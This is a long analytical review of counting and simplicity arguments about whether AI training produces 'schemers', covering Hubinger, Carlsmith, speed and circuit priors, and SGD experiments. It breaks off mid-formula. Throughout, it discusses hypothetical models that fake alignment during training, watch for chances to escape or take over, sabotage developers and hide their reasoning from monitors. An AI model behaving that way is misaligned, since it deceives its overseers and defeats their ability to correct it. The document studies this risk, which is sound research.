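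Zack Davis, a writer on the forum LessWrong, asked what counting still adds to the argument if simplicity determines the weights. He understood a counting argument as the kind of reasoning people use to conclude that their lottery ticket will lose, since most tickets lose and each is equally likely to win. His counterexample was a biased coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Nearly all guesses about its bias are wrong, but an observer can still be confident that the chance of heads is close to 60%. If all biases were equally likely beforehand, there is now about a 95% chance that the true figure lies between 57% and 63%, a range that covers only 6% of the possibilities.

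The reply was that people can count unequal possibilities by multiplying each by its relative probability. For two classes, this gives

odds of a schemer = (number of schemers / number of non-schemers) × (average weight of a schemer / average weight of a non-schemer).

The earlier illustration had 1,024 deceptive objectives and one aligned objective, and each deceptive objective had 1/32 of the aligned one's weight. Multiplying 1,024 by 1/32 gives odds of 32 to 1 in favor of a deceptive objective. The count alone doesn't determine these odds, because they also depend on the weights.

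Hubinger's total doesn't depend on the number of deceptive objectives or on indifference between them. He gives each of the 2^*b* objectives the same weight, but unequal weights would give the same total. Suppose that *b* is 10, and that half of all schemers want paperclips while the other 1,023 objectives share the rest. The probabilities of the ways to complete "long-term goal" still add up to 1, so the class still has a total weight of 2^−*c*.

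This protects his argument from one objection to indifference, since it no longer matters how anyone divides up the long-term goals. But the argument can no longer appeal to the large number of possible schemers, which made the original persuasive. It now depends on whether a model is more likely to get some long-term goal or a goal that makes it behave well for its own sake. Treating goals that take the same number of bits to specify as equally likely answers that question only after someone has chosen the language for specifying them.

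### Do misaligned goals dominate under every reasonable measure?

The participant who answered Davis accepted that a count needs a measure, but thought it hardly mattered which one. Under every measure that seems reasonable or that people can define reasonably well, he argued, AI ends up caring about something other than human values. If that were true, the choice of language would be harmless. The claim can be written as

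μ(misaligned and fits *D*) / μ(fits *D*) > 1/2 for every μ in *M*,

where *D* is the training data and *M* is the set of reasonable measures. Everything depends on what belongs in *M*. If it includes every probability distribution, the claim is false, because some distributions put all their weight on aligned models. If it includes only distributions that carry no information about what humans want, the claim is almost true by definition. The informative case is the set of measures that match how real networks learn, and nobody in the exchange described one or calculated the ratio for it.

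The infinitely wide network provides a well-defined but crude measure of this kind. In the simple model of betrayal, the chance of a hostile output could be large or negligible, depending on the correlation between the two situations, so this measure does not support the claim in general.

"Misaligned" also covers much more than scheming. A model whose only goal is its users' approval is misaligned, but it has no long-term goal to protect. Even if most goals were misaligned under every reasonable measure, those that lead to scheming might still be a small share of them.

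The same argument came up in May 2026, in the comments on a post that applied Bertrand's paradox to AI goals. The commenter with the catgirl example wrote that there are many ways to choose the space of minds, and that almost none of them give a large share to minds that value human happiness. The post's author replied that this was "a counting argument about counting arguments" and open to the same objections. "Almost none" assumes a measure over the ways of choosing a space, and nobody had specified one.

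The commenter then gave a more concrete case, a network like GPT-2, an early language model, but with a quadrillion layers. He considered every possible setting of its weights at a fixed precision. Some settings would produce a superintelligence, and he expected a vanishingly small fraction of those to be friendly. The author thought this was a more reasonable place to start. But developers train a network's weights rather than only drawing them at random.

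The commenter put the odds of a friendly superintelligence at 1 to 10^9,999 for a random network, about 20% for one that started from a model trained on human text, and perhaps 50% after further training. He stressed that he had made these figures up. The count determines only the first figure, and he agreed that almost all the work is in finding out how the details of training change that figure.

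The author preferred not to assign a probability when nobody understands the process that produces the goals. The commenter objected that people reveal a probability whenever they bet. He imagined offering a bet to an observer whom AI could not harm. The observer would win a billion dollars if superintelligence spared humanity and lose one cent if it didn't. Anyone who would take that bet must think humanity has some chance of survival. This shows that complete agnosticism is hard to maintain, but it doesn't support any particular probability, such as one near 50%.

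### Does the argument prove too much?

An argument proves too much if the same reasoning would also establish something false. The overfitting parody is meant to show that a count of functions proves too much, and Davis argued the same about a count of goals. His evidence was the coin experiment that Lauro Langosco and colleagues ran in the video game CoinRun. Moving the coin in a few training levels was enough to correct the agent's goal.

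Davis suggested that the agent learned none of the countless stranger rules that fitted the same levels because they are more complicated than going for the coin. Weighting rules by length shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the coin was moved in 2,000 of 100,000 training levels. An agent that headed for the edge except on a memorised list of those levels would need about 14,000 bits just to specify the list, while an agent that went to the coin would need no list.

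CoinRun therefore fits the restated argument well. It also shows that the simplest rule isn't always the intended one, because the agent learned the wrong goal when the coin never moved.

Davis's opponent had said that good behaviour doesn't "fall nicely out of any analysis" of what networks tend to learn. Davis asked whether image classification or speech synthesis does. Language models follow new instructions, even in other languages when the examples used to teach them to do so were in English. None of these systems would work if training rarely produced what people want.

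Another critic gave the example of a self-driving taxi trained on passengers' star ratings. There are far more ways to get good ratings while breaking road rules or cheating the rating system than while driving properly. If the number of possible behaviours determined the outcome, the taxi would be terrible. A sensible developer would build a safe car first and then adjust its behaviour, within limits, to please passengers. Developers keep the designs that worked in weaker models, so the prior is very different from one that a mathematician would choose for convenience. His opponent replied that this shows people don't know the prior, which is no reason to think it is benign.

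A commenter under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* also doubted that the success of deep learning shows a bias towards what humans want. He thought people had become good at predicting what networks will learn. When a model generalises badly, developers guess what was missing from the data, add it and try again. The CoinRun fix follows this pattern. It worked because researchers could see the agent run past the coin, whereas a competent schemer would not let them see such a failure.

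Byrnes drew the same distinction in his reply to Davis. He argued that the CoinRun agent was too limited to scheme, whereas almost any goal fits the training data of a model that can scheme. He wasn't sure scheming was a good way to think about the best language models of the time either. If scheming were ruled out for other reasons, he would agree that counting provides negligible evidence of doom.

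Davis accepted part of this and said he should have stated his assumption that networks favour fast computations as well as short descriptions.

Byrnes's reply answers the charge of proving too much, since the argument now applies only to models that can scheme, not to taxis or image classifiers. But this restriction also excludes most of the available evidence, because the experiments that refute a plain count of goals involve models that can't scheme, and so do the successes that make people trust a bias towards simplicity. Proponents can't use those successes to show that training favours schemers' goals while dismissing CoinRun as irrelevant. They can conclude from both that networks are often biased towards rules with short descriptions, but they still have to show that a schemer's goal has one.

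### The debate around *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) brought the argument to a much larger audience. A page on the book's website argues that an AI would pursue something other than what it was trained to pursue because there are many ways to perform well in training.

Duncan Sabien defended a similar view in his essay *Deadly By Default*. He compared the training data to a teal shape that developers draw, and the resulting AI to a black shape that has to match it. Many complicated black shapes match equally well, and most of them are nothing like what the developers had in mind. Sabien later mentioned an objection he hadn't had time to cover, which is that a preference for simplicity would produce the simple, boring black shape.

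Davis thought this point was too important to leave as an afterthought. If training finds roughly the simplest function that fits the data, the existence of countless complicated alternatives doesn't explain why the model would be misaligned. Sabien would have to show that the simplest function is itself misaligned. Davis thought it quite probable that AI would kill everyone, but he objected to this explanation and worried that it would fail to persuade experts.

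Sabien agreed that the bias towards simple functions is real and a reason for slightly more hope, but he didn't think it was strong enough to remove the problem. He also thought the burden of proof falls on anyone who claims to know how to choose the right data. A colleague of the book's authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) added that a black shape might look strange to people and still be simple, because it could follow regularities in the data that nobody had noticed.

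This is a better argument than the original analogy, and it involves no counting. Davis's example of such regularities is that image classifiers sometimes rely on patterns that people can't see but that do help predict the label. Their errors then come from what the data contain, rather than from the choice among endless equally good alternatives that the black shapes suggested.

The two explanations also call for different remedies. The book says that an AI's preferences might come out differently each time it is trained. If training is that unpredictable, better data may not help much. If training reliably finds simple rules, researchers can study which data lead to which rules. Davis thought the evidence favoured the second explanation, but he still expected serious danger once AI systems learn more from badly specified rewards and less from human writing.

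Gyges makes a broader objection in *Counting Arguments and AI*, which compares the case for AI doom to a creationist argument. Creationists sometimes calculate that a working protein is too improbable to have arisen by chance, but this ignores that evolution builds on what already works. A protein for seeing green would be very hard to assemble from nothing, but it is easy to reach from the protein for seeing red, because the two are about 96% alike. Gyges argues that developers likewise start from human data and existing models rather than drawing from the space of all possible minds.

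Gyges traces the counting argument through MIRI's writing. In 2008, Yudkowsky described a space of minds specified in a trillion bits or less, in which any claim about all minds has "two to the trillionth power chances" to be false. Gyges accepts that the size of a space can show that a dangerous mind is possible. But in 2013, Yudkowsky also wrote that a superintelligence with a *randomly generated* utility function would do nothing worthwhile with the galaxy. (A utility function ranks outcomes by how good they are.) Gyges takes this as evidence that Yudkowsky had a random draw in mind.

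The 2013 sentence describes what would happen if goals were random, so it could be true without being very informative about training. The argument also needs the premise that training produces goals roughly at random. Gyges is right that the size of the space can't justify this premise.

The essay's reply to Yudkowsky's use of AIXI, a theoretical model of a perfect reasoner, is less successful. AIXI uses the universal prior, which gives almost all the weight to simple hypotheses. Gyges correctly concludes that the vastness of the hypothesis space doesn't matter, but Hubinger uses the same prior to argue *for* scheming. Simple programs could get most of the weight and still be schemers.

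The comparison with evolution has a similar gap. Gyges writes that small steps go badly wrong only if researchers misjudge how far they have moved or how well they understand what they already have. A schemer would cause the second mistake by behaving well whenever researchers examined it.

### Counting as one prior among several

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) gives counting a smaller role. It treats a model's decisions as the result of many computations, which it calls "cognitive patterns". Training strengthens a pattern if the behaviour it causes leads to more reward. A pattern's final influence depends on this selection and on an "implicit prior", which covers everything else that makes some patterns more likely than others.

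Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), published by an AI safety organisation, restates the three main kinds of motivation that selection favours most:

- Fitness-seekers want the influence itself or something that directly causes it, such as reward.
- Schemers want something that influence would help them get later.
- Kludges are mixtures of narrower motives that together produce well-rewarded behaviour.

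All three can behave identically in training, so the choice between them may depend on the prior as well as selection. The 2025 post lists counting as one consideration within the prior. Counting favours schemers over fitness-seekers because many long-term motivations lead to scheming. A preference for speed favours fitness-seekers because schemers have more reasoning to do. A schemer that only pursues reward in training might also become a reward-seeker, because the unused parts of its motivation could gradually disappear.

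The post lists simplicity separately from counting, which risks using the same advantage twice. In the earlier illustration, each deceptive objective takes 25 bits, and the class as a whole takes 15 because it contains 1,024 of them. Someone who multiplied the weight of the class by 1,024 again would get odds of 32,768 to 1 instead of 32 to 1. The two considerations can be combined only if "simplicity" refers to a single goal, which the post says is the usual meaning.

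Selection could also change the odds that Hubinger holds fixed in his sum. He assumes that schemers and aligned models do equally well in training. The post gives reasons why schemers might do slightly worse. For example, they might try to copy themselves out of the developers' control, or mistake a test for a real chance to seize power. If schemers start with an advantage of 32 to 1 and lose 1% of their relative influence in each round of training, the advantage disappears after about 345 rounds, and after 500 the odds are nearly 5 to 1 against them. Testing by developers could instead favor schemers, because a schemer wants to be deployed and so has a reason to pass.

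One reader commented that counting arguments are invalid unless grounded in a discussion of what networks tend to learn. Another asked whether there was recent research on the priors the post lists. The post's author knew of very little, but pointed to a basic project proposal for studying simplicity, speed and how prominent a goal is to the model.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), a follow-up by the same author, adds that AI systems may change their motivations by reflecting on them, and that this could matter more than anything in the original model. It also predicts that AI systems will influence one another's motivations after deployment, much as people do through culture. If so, even an exact measure over the networks that training produces would not settle which goals they eventually pursue.

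## Are a schemer's goals simpler to specify?

A preference for short descriptions favours schemers only if a schemer takes fewer bits to describe overall than an aligned model. In Hubinger's sum, this means that *a*, the length of an aligned objective, has to exceed *c*, the length of "long-term goal", plus any bits needed for the scheming itself. Hubinger assumed in his 2024 comment that *c* is smaller than *a*. He had argued for this in his 2022 talk, and a reader disputed it in the comments.

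### Hubinger's estimates for the three classes

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* compares the simplest objective that a model in each class could have:

- An internally aligned model (Hubinger's Christ) stores the whole training objective, so its goal is as complex as whatever the developers want.
- A corrigibly aligned model (Luther) stores a *pointer*, a shorter instruction that leads to what the developers want.
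- A deceptively aligned model (Pascal) stores the shortest long-term goal there is, perhaps paperclips or stamps.

The first two lengths grow as the training task gets more complicated, while the third stays the same. Hubinger concludes that the schemer will have the shortest objective once the task is complicated enough.

Hubinger says that developers are "some number of bits underwater" and that nobody knows how many. He doesn't assign a number of bits to any class. If the gap is 10 bits, he thinks a measure like training an ensemble of models might close it, but at 10,000 bits, developers might have to fundamentally redesign training. A reader asked what two or four times as much pressure against deception would achieve. Hubinger answered that this amounts to one or two bits, and that he would be surprised if the gap were that small in either direction.

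He is less worried about simple training objectives. Predicting text is such a simple task that training might give a model that goal directly. He estimated about a 70% chance that endlessly scaling up text prediction would eventually produce a schemer, compared with 90% for reinforcement learning in complex environments.

Hubinger thinks that even a pointer is complex to specify. He compares a model to a duckling, which follows the first thing it sees after hatching, usually its mother but possibly a human. A model's pointer could similarly pick out the wrong thing, such as the reward value stored in a computer or whatever the head of the company says. Either pointer would work most of the time, but the model would lose reward on training examples where the pointer's target differs from what the developers want. A schemer avoids this problem because it uses all its information about what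 its trainers reward, and changes its behavior as soon as it learns that they want something different.

### Code length and parameter count

Carlsmith's *Simplicity arguments* describes two things "simple" could mean. One is Hubinger's measure, the length of the network's algorithm when rewritten as code. The other, which Carlsmith often uses, is "parameter simplicity", roughly the number of weights the network uses to encode the algorithm. This measure doesn't require choosing a programming language. It also gives a reason to expect training to favor simple goals, because any weights the goal leaves free can do other things that earn reward.

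An algorithm that takes less code to write does not always take fewer weights to implement in a neural network. "Repeat this step a thousand times" is a short line of Python, but a network that passes its input once through a stack of separate layers has no loop, so it may need separate weights for each repetition.

Carlsmith also doubts that the usual explanation for a simplicity bias covers goals. A learner that prefers simple theories does well because patterns in the world tend to be simple. Unless there are objective moral facts, there is no correct goal for a model to discover, so a simple goal wouldn't be more accurate than a complicated one. Training would have to extend the preference for simplicity from facts, where it is useful, to goals.

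Carlsmith then estimates how much a schemer could save. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses no more than 1% of them to store 10,000 or more concepts about as complex as honesty. Each concept takes up at most about a million parameters. If a schemer's goal took only one parameter, it would save 999,999 parameters compared with a goal that includes honesty, or about a millionth of the network. Carlsmith considers this a generous upper limit.

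Carlsmith also notes that the developers' goal may be much simpler than "human values", such as getting gold coins in the current episode. In other work, Hubinger and his co-authors wrote that minimising next-word prediction error is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. Carlsmith doesn't see why minimising that error would be a much simpler goal than seeking reward in the current episode.

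### Pointing to what the model already knows

Even a millionth of the network probably overstates the saving, because a schemer can't do without the concept of honesty. The argument runs as follows:

1. To do well in varied training, a model has to know what its trainers want.
2. A schemer needs this knowledge as much as an honest model does, because it has to act as though it cared.
3. Both models therefore pay for the concept, and the cost cancels.
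4. The honest model needs only one more thing, a reference to the concept that makes it the goal.
5. A schemer needs a reference too, to paperclips or whatever else it wants.
6. The difference between the two goals is the difference in length between the two references.

Robert Kirk made a similar argument in the comments under *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. A schemer's planning has to include something like "do well on *this* for now", so it needs an internal reference to the training objective. An honest model could use the same reference as its goal.

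Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty, to see whether one reference could be longer than another. *Wabi-sabi* may be the harder concept to learn, but once a model has learned both, it is not obvious that pursuing one takes more parameters than pursuing the other.

References to concepts would differ in length if the model kept its concepts in a numbered list with the simplest first. Pleasure might be entry 15, which takes 4 bits in binary, and *wabi-sabi* entry 125,355, which takes 17. In another of Carlsmith's examples, the developers' goal is entry 12,634 (14 bits) and reward is entry 35,364 (16 bits). If at least one of the first hundred entries would work as a schemer's goal, a reference to it takes at most 7 bits. Carlsmith thinks this is probably the best way to make the simplicity argument, as long as nobody takes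 the list too literally.

Hubinger replied to Kirk that a schemer can build its reference to the training objective while it runs, whereas an honest model needs that reference written into its weights. Kirk responded that an honest model could have the goal "do what the training process incentivises" and work out the details while it runs, as a schemer does.

Kirk changed his mind after a conversation with Hubinger. He was persuaded by an extreme case in which training favours only short descriptions. The model might then store little more than the laws of physics and work out everything else, including what people want, each time it ran. With no stored concept of the training objective to refer to, an honest model's goal would have to spell out that objective in full. A schemer could still have a very short goal and deduce the rest.

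Kirk's original objection seems stronger for real networks, which have limited computation for each output and couldn't derive human wishes from physics every time. Large language models evidently store many human concepts in their weights. Hubinger's reply therefore works much better under the universal prior, which ignores running time, than for real networks.

The duckling problem remains, because a network's concept of what its developers want may be slightly wrong. But a model with a slightly wrong concept will often pursue something close to what they want, such as their approval, and a model that wants approval now is misaligned without being a schemer. An imprecise concept therefore adds more to the risk of misalignment in general than to the risk of scheming, unless training is thorough enough to eliminate all of these nearby goals.

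Kirk also questioned whether long-term goals are simple to specify, which bears on *c*. Hubinger describes a model that already wants gold coins in this episode and needs only a small change to want them forever. But many of the habits that help in training depend on time. Kirk's example is starting to wrap up a task so that the model can present its work to a human, a habit that is useful only near the end of an episode and has no obvious long-term version.

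### Is fifty bits a lot?

Carlsmith roughly estimates the most parameters a schemer could save in referring to its goal. Suppose a model knows 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion, and any of them could become a goal. A 50-bit label is enough to identify each one. If an honest goal's label is about average length and each bit takes one parameter, a schemer needs at most 50 fewer parameters, out of a trillion. Carlsmith considers this very small.

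Hubinger's formula suggests the opposite, because each bit doubles the odds, so an advantage of 50 bits makes a schemer about 10¹⁵ times as likely. The disagreement is over how much each bit of simplicity affects which model training produces. If simplicity matters only because it frees parameters that help a model earn reward, freeing 50 of them would have no noticeable effect. If gradient descent finds networks with probability proportional to a prior that halves with every added bit, a 50-bit advantage would be overwhelming, but Carlsmith doesn't assume that training works this way.

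The pointer argument matters even if Hubinger is right about how training responds. Fernandez started from about 10,000 bits for human values, but pointing to those values instead of spelling them out reduces this to around 50 bits, or about six typed characters. A small amount of extra machinery for scheming could then cancel the schemer's whole advantage in simplicity.

Strong selection for simplicity could also produce goals unrelated to training. If "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, a model trained on gold coins should end up pursuing hydrogen, even if hydrogen never came up in training. Carlsmith is sceptical of this, and in most stories about schemers, their goals have some connection to their training. Simplicity could explain that connection if concepts that matter in training become simpler for the model to pursue. But this would make non-schemers' goals simpler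 too, because nothing matters more in training than reward and the developers' own objective.

Strong selection for simple goals also weakens the motive for scheming. A model plays along partly to protect its goal from change, but playing along doesn't protect the goal if training will keep simplifying it regardless. Hubinger suggested to Carlsmith that a model might still play along because its goal could turn out to be the simplest. Carlsmith answered that this reason wouldn't apply to a model able to tell that its goal isn't the simplest.

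He concludes that schemers probably do have somewhat simpler goals, other things equal, but that the difference may be very small.

### The extra reasoning

In his report's section on arguments against scheming, Carlsmith lists the reasoning that only a schemer has to do. It has to reason from "I want paperclips" to "I should do well in training", and keep checking whether the time has come to escape or take over. Some schemers would also sabotage their developers' work in the meantime, which requires planning the sabotage and covering it up.

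He finds the first step fairly easy and the second much harder, at least for models only somewhat more capable than people. He compares the second step to planning a coup in a heavily policed state where the police control much of the news and constantly try to trick citizens into rebelling. A model that waits too long gives its developers time to fix the problem. If it thinks too much about its chances, it does worse at its assigned task, and training penalises it.

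Carlsmith roughly compares the extra reasoning a schemer does with the benefit of a simpler goal. In his example, a network has 1,000 layers and performs at most 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If deciding to play along takes ten steps, and the model can't start its task until it has finished them, the decision uses about 0.1% of its computation. The simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of its parameters, using the generous estimate for honesty. Carlsmith thinks it would be strange if the smaller percentage mattered more, and he expects the extra reasoning to outweigh the saving in parameters.

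The saving is a percentage of the network's parameters, while the loss is a percentage of its computation. The comparison holds unless losing 1% of the parameters hurts performance about a thousand times as much as losing 1% of the computation. It also assumes that the rest of the network does no work on the task during the ten steps of reasoning. If the reasoning used only 1% of the network and the other 99% kept working on the task, the computation lost would fall to 0.001%, which is ten times the saving instead of a thousand times.

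Carlsmith gives similar warnings about models that reason in parallel or have a memory. He also thinks larger factors, such as when the developers stop training, could outweigh both effects.

In the same part of the report, Carlsmith makes a more speculative argument about motivation. He imagines two equally clever people who spend a million years stacking bricks. One loves stacking bricks, and the other does it for money to make paperclips. Carlsmith would bet on the first to do better, because that person has more of the habits and tastes that make a good bricklayer. If a model's goals are a jumble of such habits, a model that cares directly about its task may outperform a schemer. Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on this argument, partly because people with purely practical motives often do very well.

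### Priors that charge for computation

The universal prior ignores running time, so it doesn't penalise this reasoning, but a *speed prior* does. As *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022) explains, deceptive programs use computation to plan their deception, so a training process that favours fast programs may be less likely to select them.

In its simplest form, a prior of this kind gives a program of *n* bits that runs for *t* steps a weight proportional to

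2^−(*n* + *rt*),

where *r* is the number of bits charged for each step. In the illustration with one aligned objective, schemers had an advantage of 5 bits. If scheming takes ten extra steps, a charge of half a bit per step brings the odds back to even, and a charge of one bit makes an honest model 32 times as likely as a schemer.

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) compares three designs that all do well in training:

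| Design | What it stores | What it does each time |
|---|---|---|
| Fast honest | A way to find the training goal | Pursues that goal |
| Fast deceptive | The same, plus its own goal and a test for being out of training | Runs the test, then pursues one of the two goals |
| Simple deceptive | Its own very simple goal | Works out that it should play along, and what the training goal is |

The test could be to search for the factors of a published number that is too large for anyone to factor yet. Finding them would show that the date is later than the model's training. The fast deceptive design is slightly longer and slightly slower than the honest one, so neither a simplicity prior nor a speed prior would favour it. The simple deceptive design is shorter than the honest one but slower, so whether it is favoured depends on *r*.

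The 2022 post argues that storing a fact usually takes less computation than working it out again, because a search has to consider wrong answers before it finds the right one. The author calls this a vague intuition. He suggests starting with a tight limit on a model's computation time and relaxing it until the model performs well. The honest design would succeed first, because the deceptive designs have to do everything it does and more. The post accepts that the honest design takes longer to describe, but if the pointer argument is right, the difference may be very small.

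Hubinger is more sceptical. In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), he agrees that planning to deceive is one step further from the task than planning to do it, but he raises three problems:

- A prior that cares only about speed favours giant lookup tables, which don't generalise. Developers need to add a preference for simplicity, and it is then hard to know whether the honest model's time saving is worth its extra length.
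- A schemer with memory can work out what its trainers want once and look it up afterwards.
- A model may search for algorithms of its own, and the fastest search doesn't necessarily find the fastest algorithm.

He also doubts that developers can use a speed prior without making the model generalize worse. If developers train a model to simulate balls bouncing around in a box, using examples where each ball hits only its neighbours, the fastest program checks only for collisions between neighbours. That program fails once the balls mix. A simplicity prior would favour a general rule for collisions between any two balls.

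*How likely is deceptive alignment?* adds evidence from translation models of different sizes. The smallest model that fitted its training data perfectly did worse on new text than either smaller or larger ones. Hubinger uses size as a proxy for computation and concludes that selecting for speed leads to bad generalisation. A commenter under *Musings on the Speed Prior* objected that such experiments vary a network's width, which barely changes its running time because neurons in the same layer work in parallel. Hubinger's essay partly anticipates this by noting that networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform equally well, so developers could probably penalise depth without losing much performance.

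### Deception inside the smallest circuit

A *circuit prior* penalizes a computation for each logic gate it needs. Each gate adds to both the length of the description and the amount of computation, so nobody has to choose how to weigh one against the other. Lookup tables also need gates, so very large ones receive a large penalty. In March 2022, *Musings on the Speed Prior* still left open the possibility that a circuit prior would rule out deception.

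Hubinger had already published an argument against this in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019):

1. Take a varied set of tasks, such as "classify this image using these training examples". Suppose that the smallest circuit for the whole set works by learning, so it searches for a good policy for each task and then runs it.
2. Suppose that on at least one of these tasks the search finds a deceptive policy.
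3. Combine all the tasks into one big task.
4. The smallest circuit for the big task is the same circuit as before, so it behaves deceptively on part of that task.

The circuit has no wasted gates, but it was selected for finding good policies with little computation, and such a search may find a simple policy instead of a fast one. If simple policies tend to be deceptive, the policy it finds may still be deceptive.

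The proof is sound but assumes a lot. One commenter noticed that it never uses any property of deception, so it would work just as well for any other behaviour. Another asked why the smallest circuit would learn at all instead of having the right answers built in. People use machine learning because they can't write the direct program, and a prior that favours efficiency should remove unnecessary search as well as unnecessary deception. Hubinger replied that learning may be the most efficient method for a large enough set of tasks. For example, he would be surprised if anything beat a method like gradient descent at finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped curve. The second step, that the search finds a schemer on some task, has no independent support.

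In the comments under the 2024 critique, Hubinger wrote that he no longer thought a circuit prior might eliminate deceptive alignment. He gave no reason there, though the possibility of an inner search would explain the change. He added that finding any prior that reasonably rules out deception seemed infeasible, and that he now had more hope for experiments.

Belrose rejected the whole approach. She wrote that deep learning adjusts the parameters of one circuit whose structure, size and running time never change, rather than searching over programs or circuits of different sizes, so speed priors and circuit priors don't apply. Hubinger answered that restricting the formalism to algorithms of a fixed size is trivial, and that he usually does so. Belrose asked for an example, because she couldn't see how to give every program the same length, or every circuit the same size, and still have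 a prior over them.

Belrose is right that a schemer's extra thoughts don't lengthen a single pass through an ordinary network, since the hardware does the same arithmetic either way. But those thoughts do take up capacity that the network could use for its task. One reader of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggested that slowness can count against a pattern of thought only by lowering its reward, which would make speed a form of selection rather than a prior. On this view, scheming still has a disadvantage despite Belrose's objection, but the disadvantage disappears if the network has spare capacity.

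### Which costs cancel?

Byrnes's answer to such costs was that a discussion of powerful AI already takes the ability to plan and deceive for granted.

This is correct for everything that a capable honest model also has:

| What the model needs | Honest model | Schemer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the world and of what its trainers want | Yes | Yes |
| General ability to plan and to model other people | Yes | Yes |
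| A reference to its goal | To what its trainers want | To some long-term goal |
| A step from its own goal to pleasing its trainers | No | Yes |
| A check for chances to defect | No | Yes |

The first two rows cancel, but the last two don't, because having an ability is different from using it. A chess player who can calculate ten moves ahead still needs time to do so every turn. Similarly, a schemer has to use some of its planning ability to decide whether to behave, while an honest model can use all of it on the task.

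When asked at his talk whether a schemer must be more complex, Hubinger said that it only has to compute more. The weights needn't contain the step from wanting paperclips to behaving well, because the model can deduce it while running. A schemer therefore needs either extra computation, to deduce this step each time, or extra parameters, to store the conclusion. Carlsmith mentions that storing the conclusion also carries a risk for the schemer. Once "do well in training" drives the model's behaviour directly, training might keep that rule and discard the goal that led to it.

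Memory greatly reduces the extra computation a schemer needs. If a model decides once to play along and remembers that decision for the next thousand inputs, Carlsmith's figure of 0.1% of computation falls to 0.0001%, which equals his upper limit on the percentage of parameters saved. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* says its argument may fail for models that remember things between episodes, and recommends that developers avoid building them. Memory helps less with checking for chances to defect, because new ones can appear at any time.

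The amount of extra reasoning that deception requires also varies from one input to another. Hubinger suggested in his talk that a model that writes out its reasoning has an incentive to keep it short on each input. On easy inputs, the shortest reasoning would be honest, because deception only adds steps. On hard inputs, the model has to reason at length anyway, and deception might be the easiest approach. A penalty on average length could therefore produce a model that deceives only on hard inputs.

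*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* is more hopeful about models that reason in many steps. Its author expects that what a model learned from its initial training text will still strongly influence those steps, and thinks other pressures on them may be benign too. Hubinger doubted that reading the written steps would help much. Training against visible deception removes the schemers that reveal their plans, but he thought the simplest schemer that hides its plans would be only slightly more complex. He estimated the added complexity at about two bits, which could matter if the original gap in complexity were very small but wouldn't help if it were 10,000 bits.

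## What do trained networks show about inductive bias?

Both restatements make assumptions that experiments can test. The version about parameters assumes that gradient descent produces each kind of network about as often as randomly sampling parameters would, and the version about programs assumes that training favours short descriptions. Most of the experiments measure which functions training tends to produce in small networks that classify images or compute logical functions. None of these networks has anything like a long-term goal.

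### Gradient descent against random drawing

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues trained the same network a million times, from different random starting weights, to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each. Every run used the same 10,000 training images and stopped as soon as the network labelled them all correctly. Mingard and colleagues then recorded how it labelled 100 new images. They counted each possible list of 100 labels as a different function, so about 10³⁰ functions fitted the training data.

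They compared these results with a million random draws from the networks that fit the data, using the infinitely wide version of the network for the draws. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both procedures, and each function's two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The trained networks got 1.88% of the new images wrong on average, and the random draws 1.61%. Results were broadly similar for photographs of clothing, film reviews and several variants of gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues concluded that networks generalise mainly because of the parameter-function map, and that gradient descent adds only smaller corrections.

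They also tried the neural tangent kernel, which Belrose had suggested as a more realistic model of training. The functions it produced accounted for only 66% of what SGD found, compared with 98% for random sampling.

This is good evidence against the argument from counting functions, since a uniform choice among 10³⁰ functions would almost never produce the few that SGD keeps finding. It is weaker evidence for a claim about scheming. A factor of ten hardly matters on a scale of 30 orders of magnitude, but it amounts to 3.3 bits, and the schemers' advantage in the earlier illustration was only five bits. The experiment also treats two networks as the same function if they agree on 100 ordinary images, so it would not distinguish a schemer from an honest model that behaves the same way on those images.

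Later experiments found a larger difference between the two procedures when training data are scarce. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tried to reconcile two conflicting results. One group had drawn random networks until it found some that fitted up to 32 training examples, and these networks generalised worse than trained ones. Another group had used far more data and found that typical networks with low training loss often did as well as trained ones, or better.

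Pakman and colleagues studied networks whose weights could only be −1 or 1, with about 76,000 weights in the smallest design. They estimated how many of the possible settings had each combination of training and test accuracy. Their method takes a random walk through the settings, flipping a few weights at a time, and favours moves towards combinations that the walk has rarely visited. The frequency of each combination can then be worked out from how strongly the method had to correct for it. For the smallest design on handwritten digits, with ten possible labels, the accuracy on new images was:

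| Training images | Random drawing | Gradient descent on all images at once | SGD on small batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

SGD's lead over random sampling shrank from 27 percentage points to 7. The gap also shrank overall with two other designs and with a second set of images, though not at every step.

Some of this convergence would happen regardless of what the procedures had in common. When the training data nearly determine the label of a new image, any method that fits the data will label it the same way. The procedures can differ only where the data leave the answer open, and with 30 images they differ a lot. Ordinary training data, even trillions of words of them, leave open whether a model would seize power if it could get away with it. The close agreement in the 2020 experiment, which used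 10,000 images, is therefore weak evidence that random drawing predicts what gradient descent would do in the case that matters for scheming.

### The Levin-type bound

Carlsmith mentions a theoretical reason to expect a bias towards simplicity even before training starts, known as the Levin bound, and adds that he hasn't investigated it in any depth. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, use a version of it for neural networks:

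*P*(*f*) ≲ 2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*).

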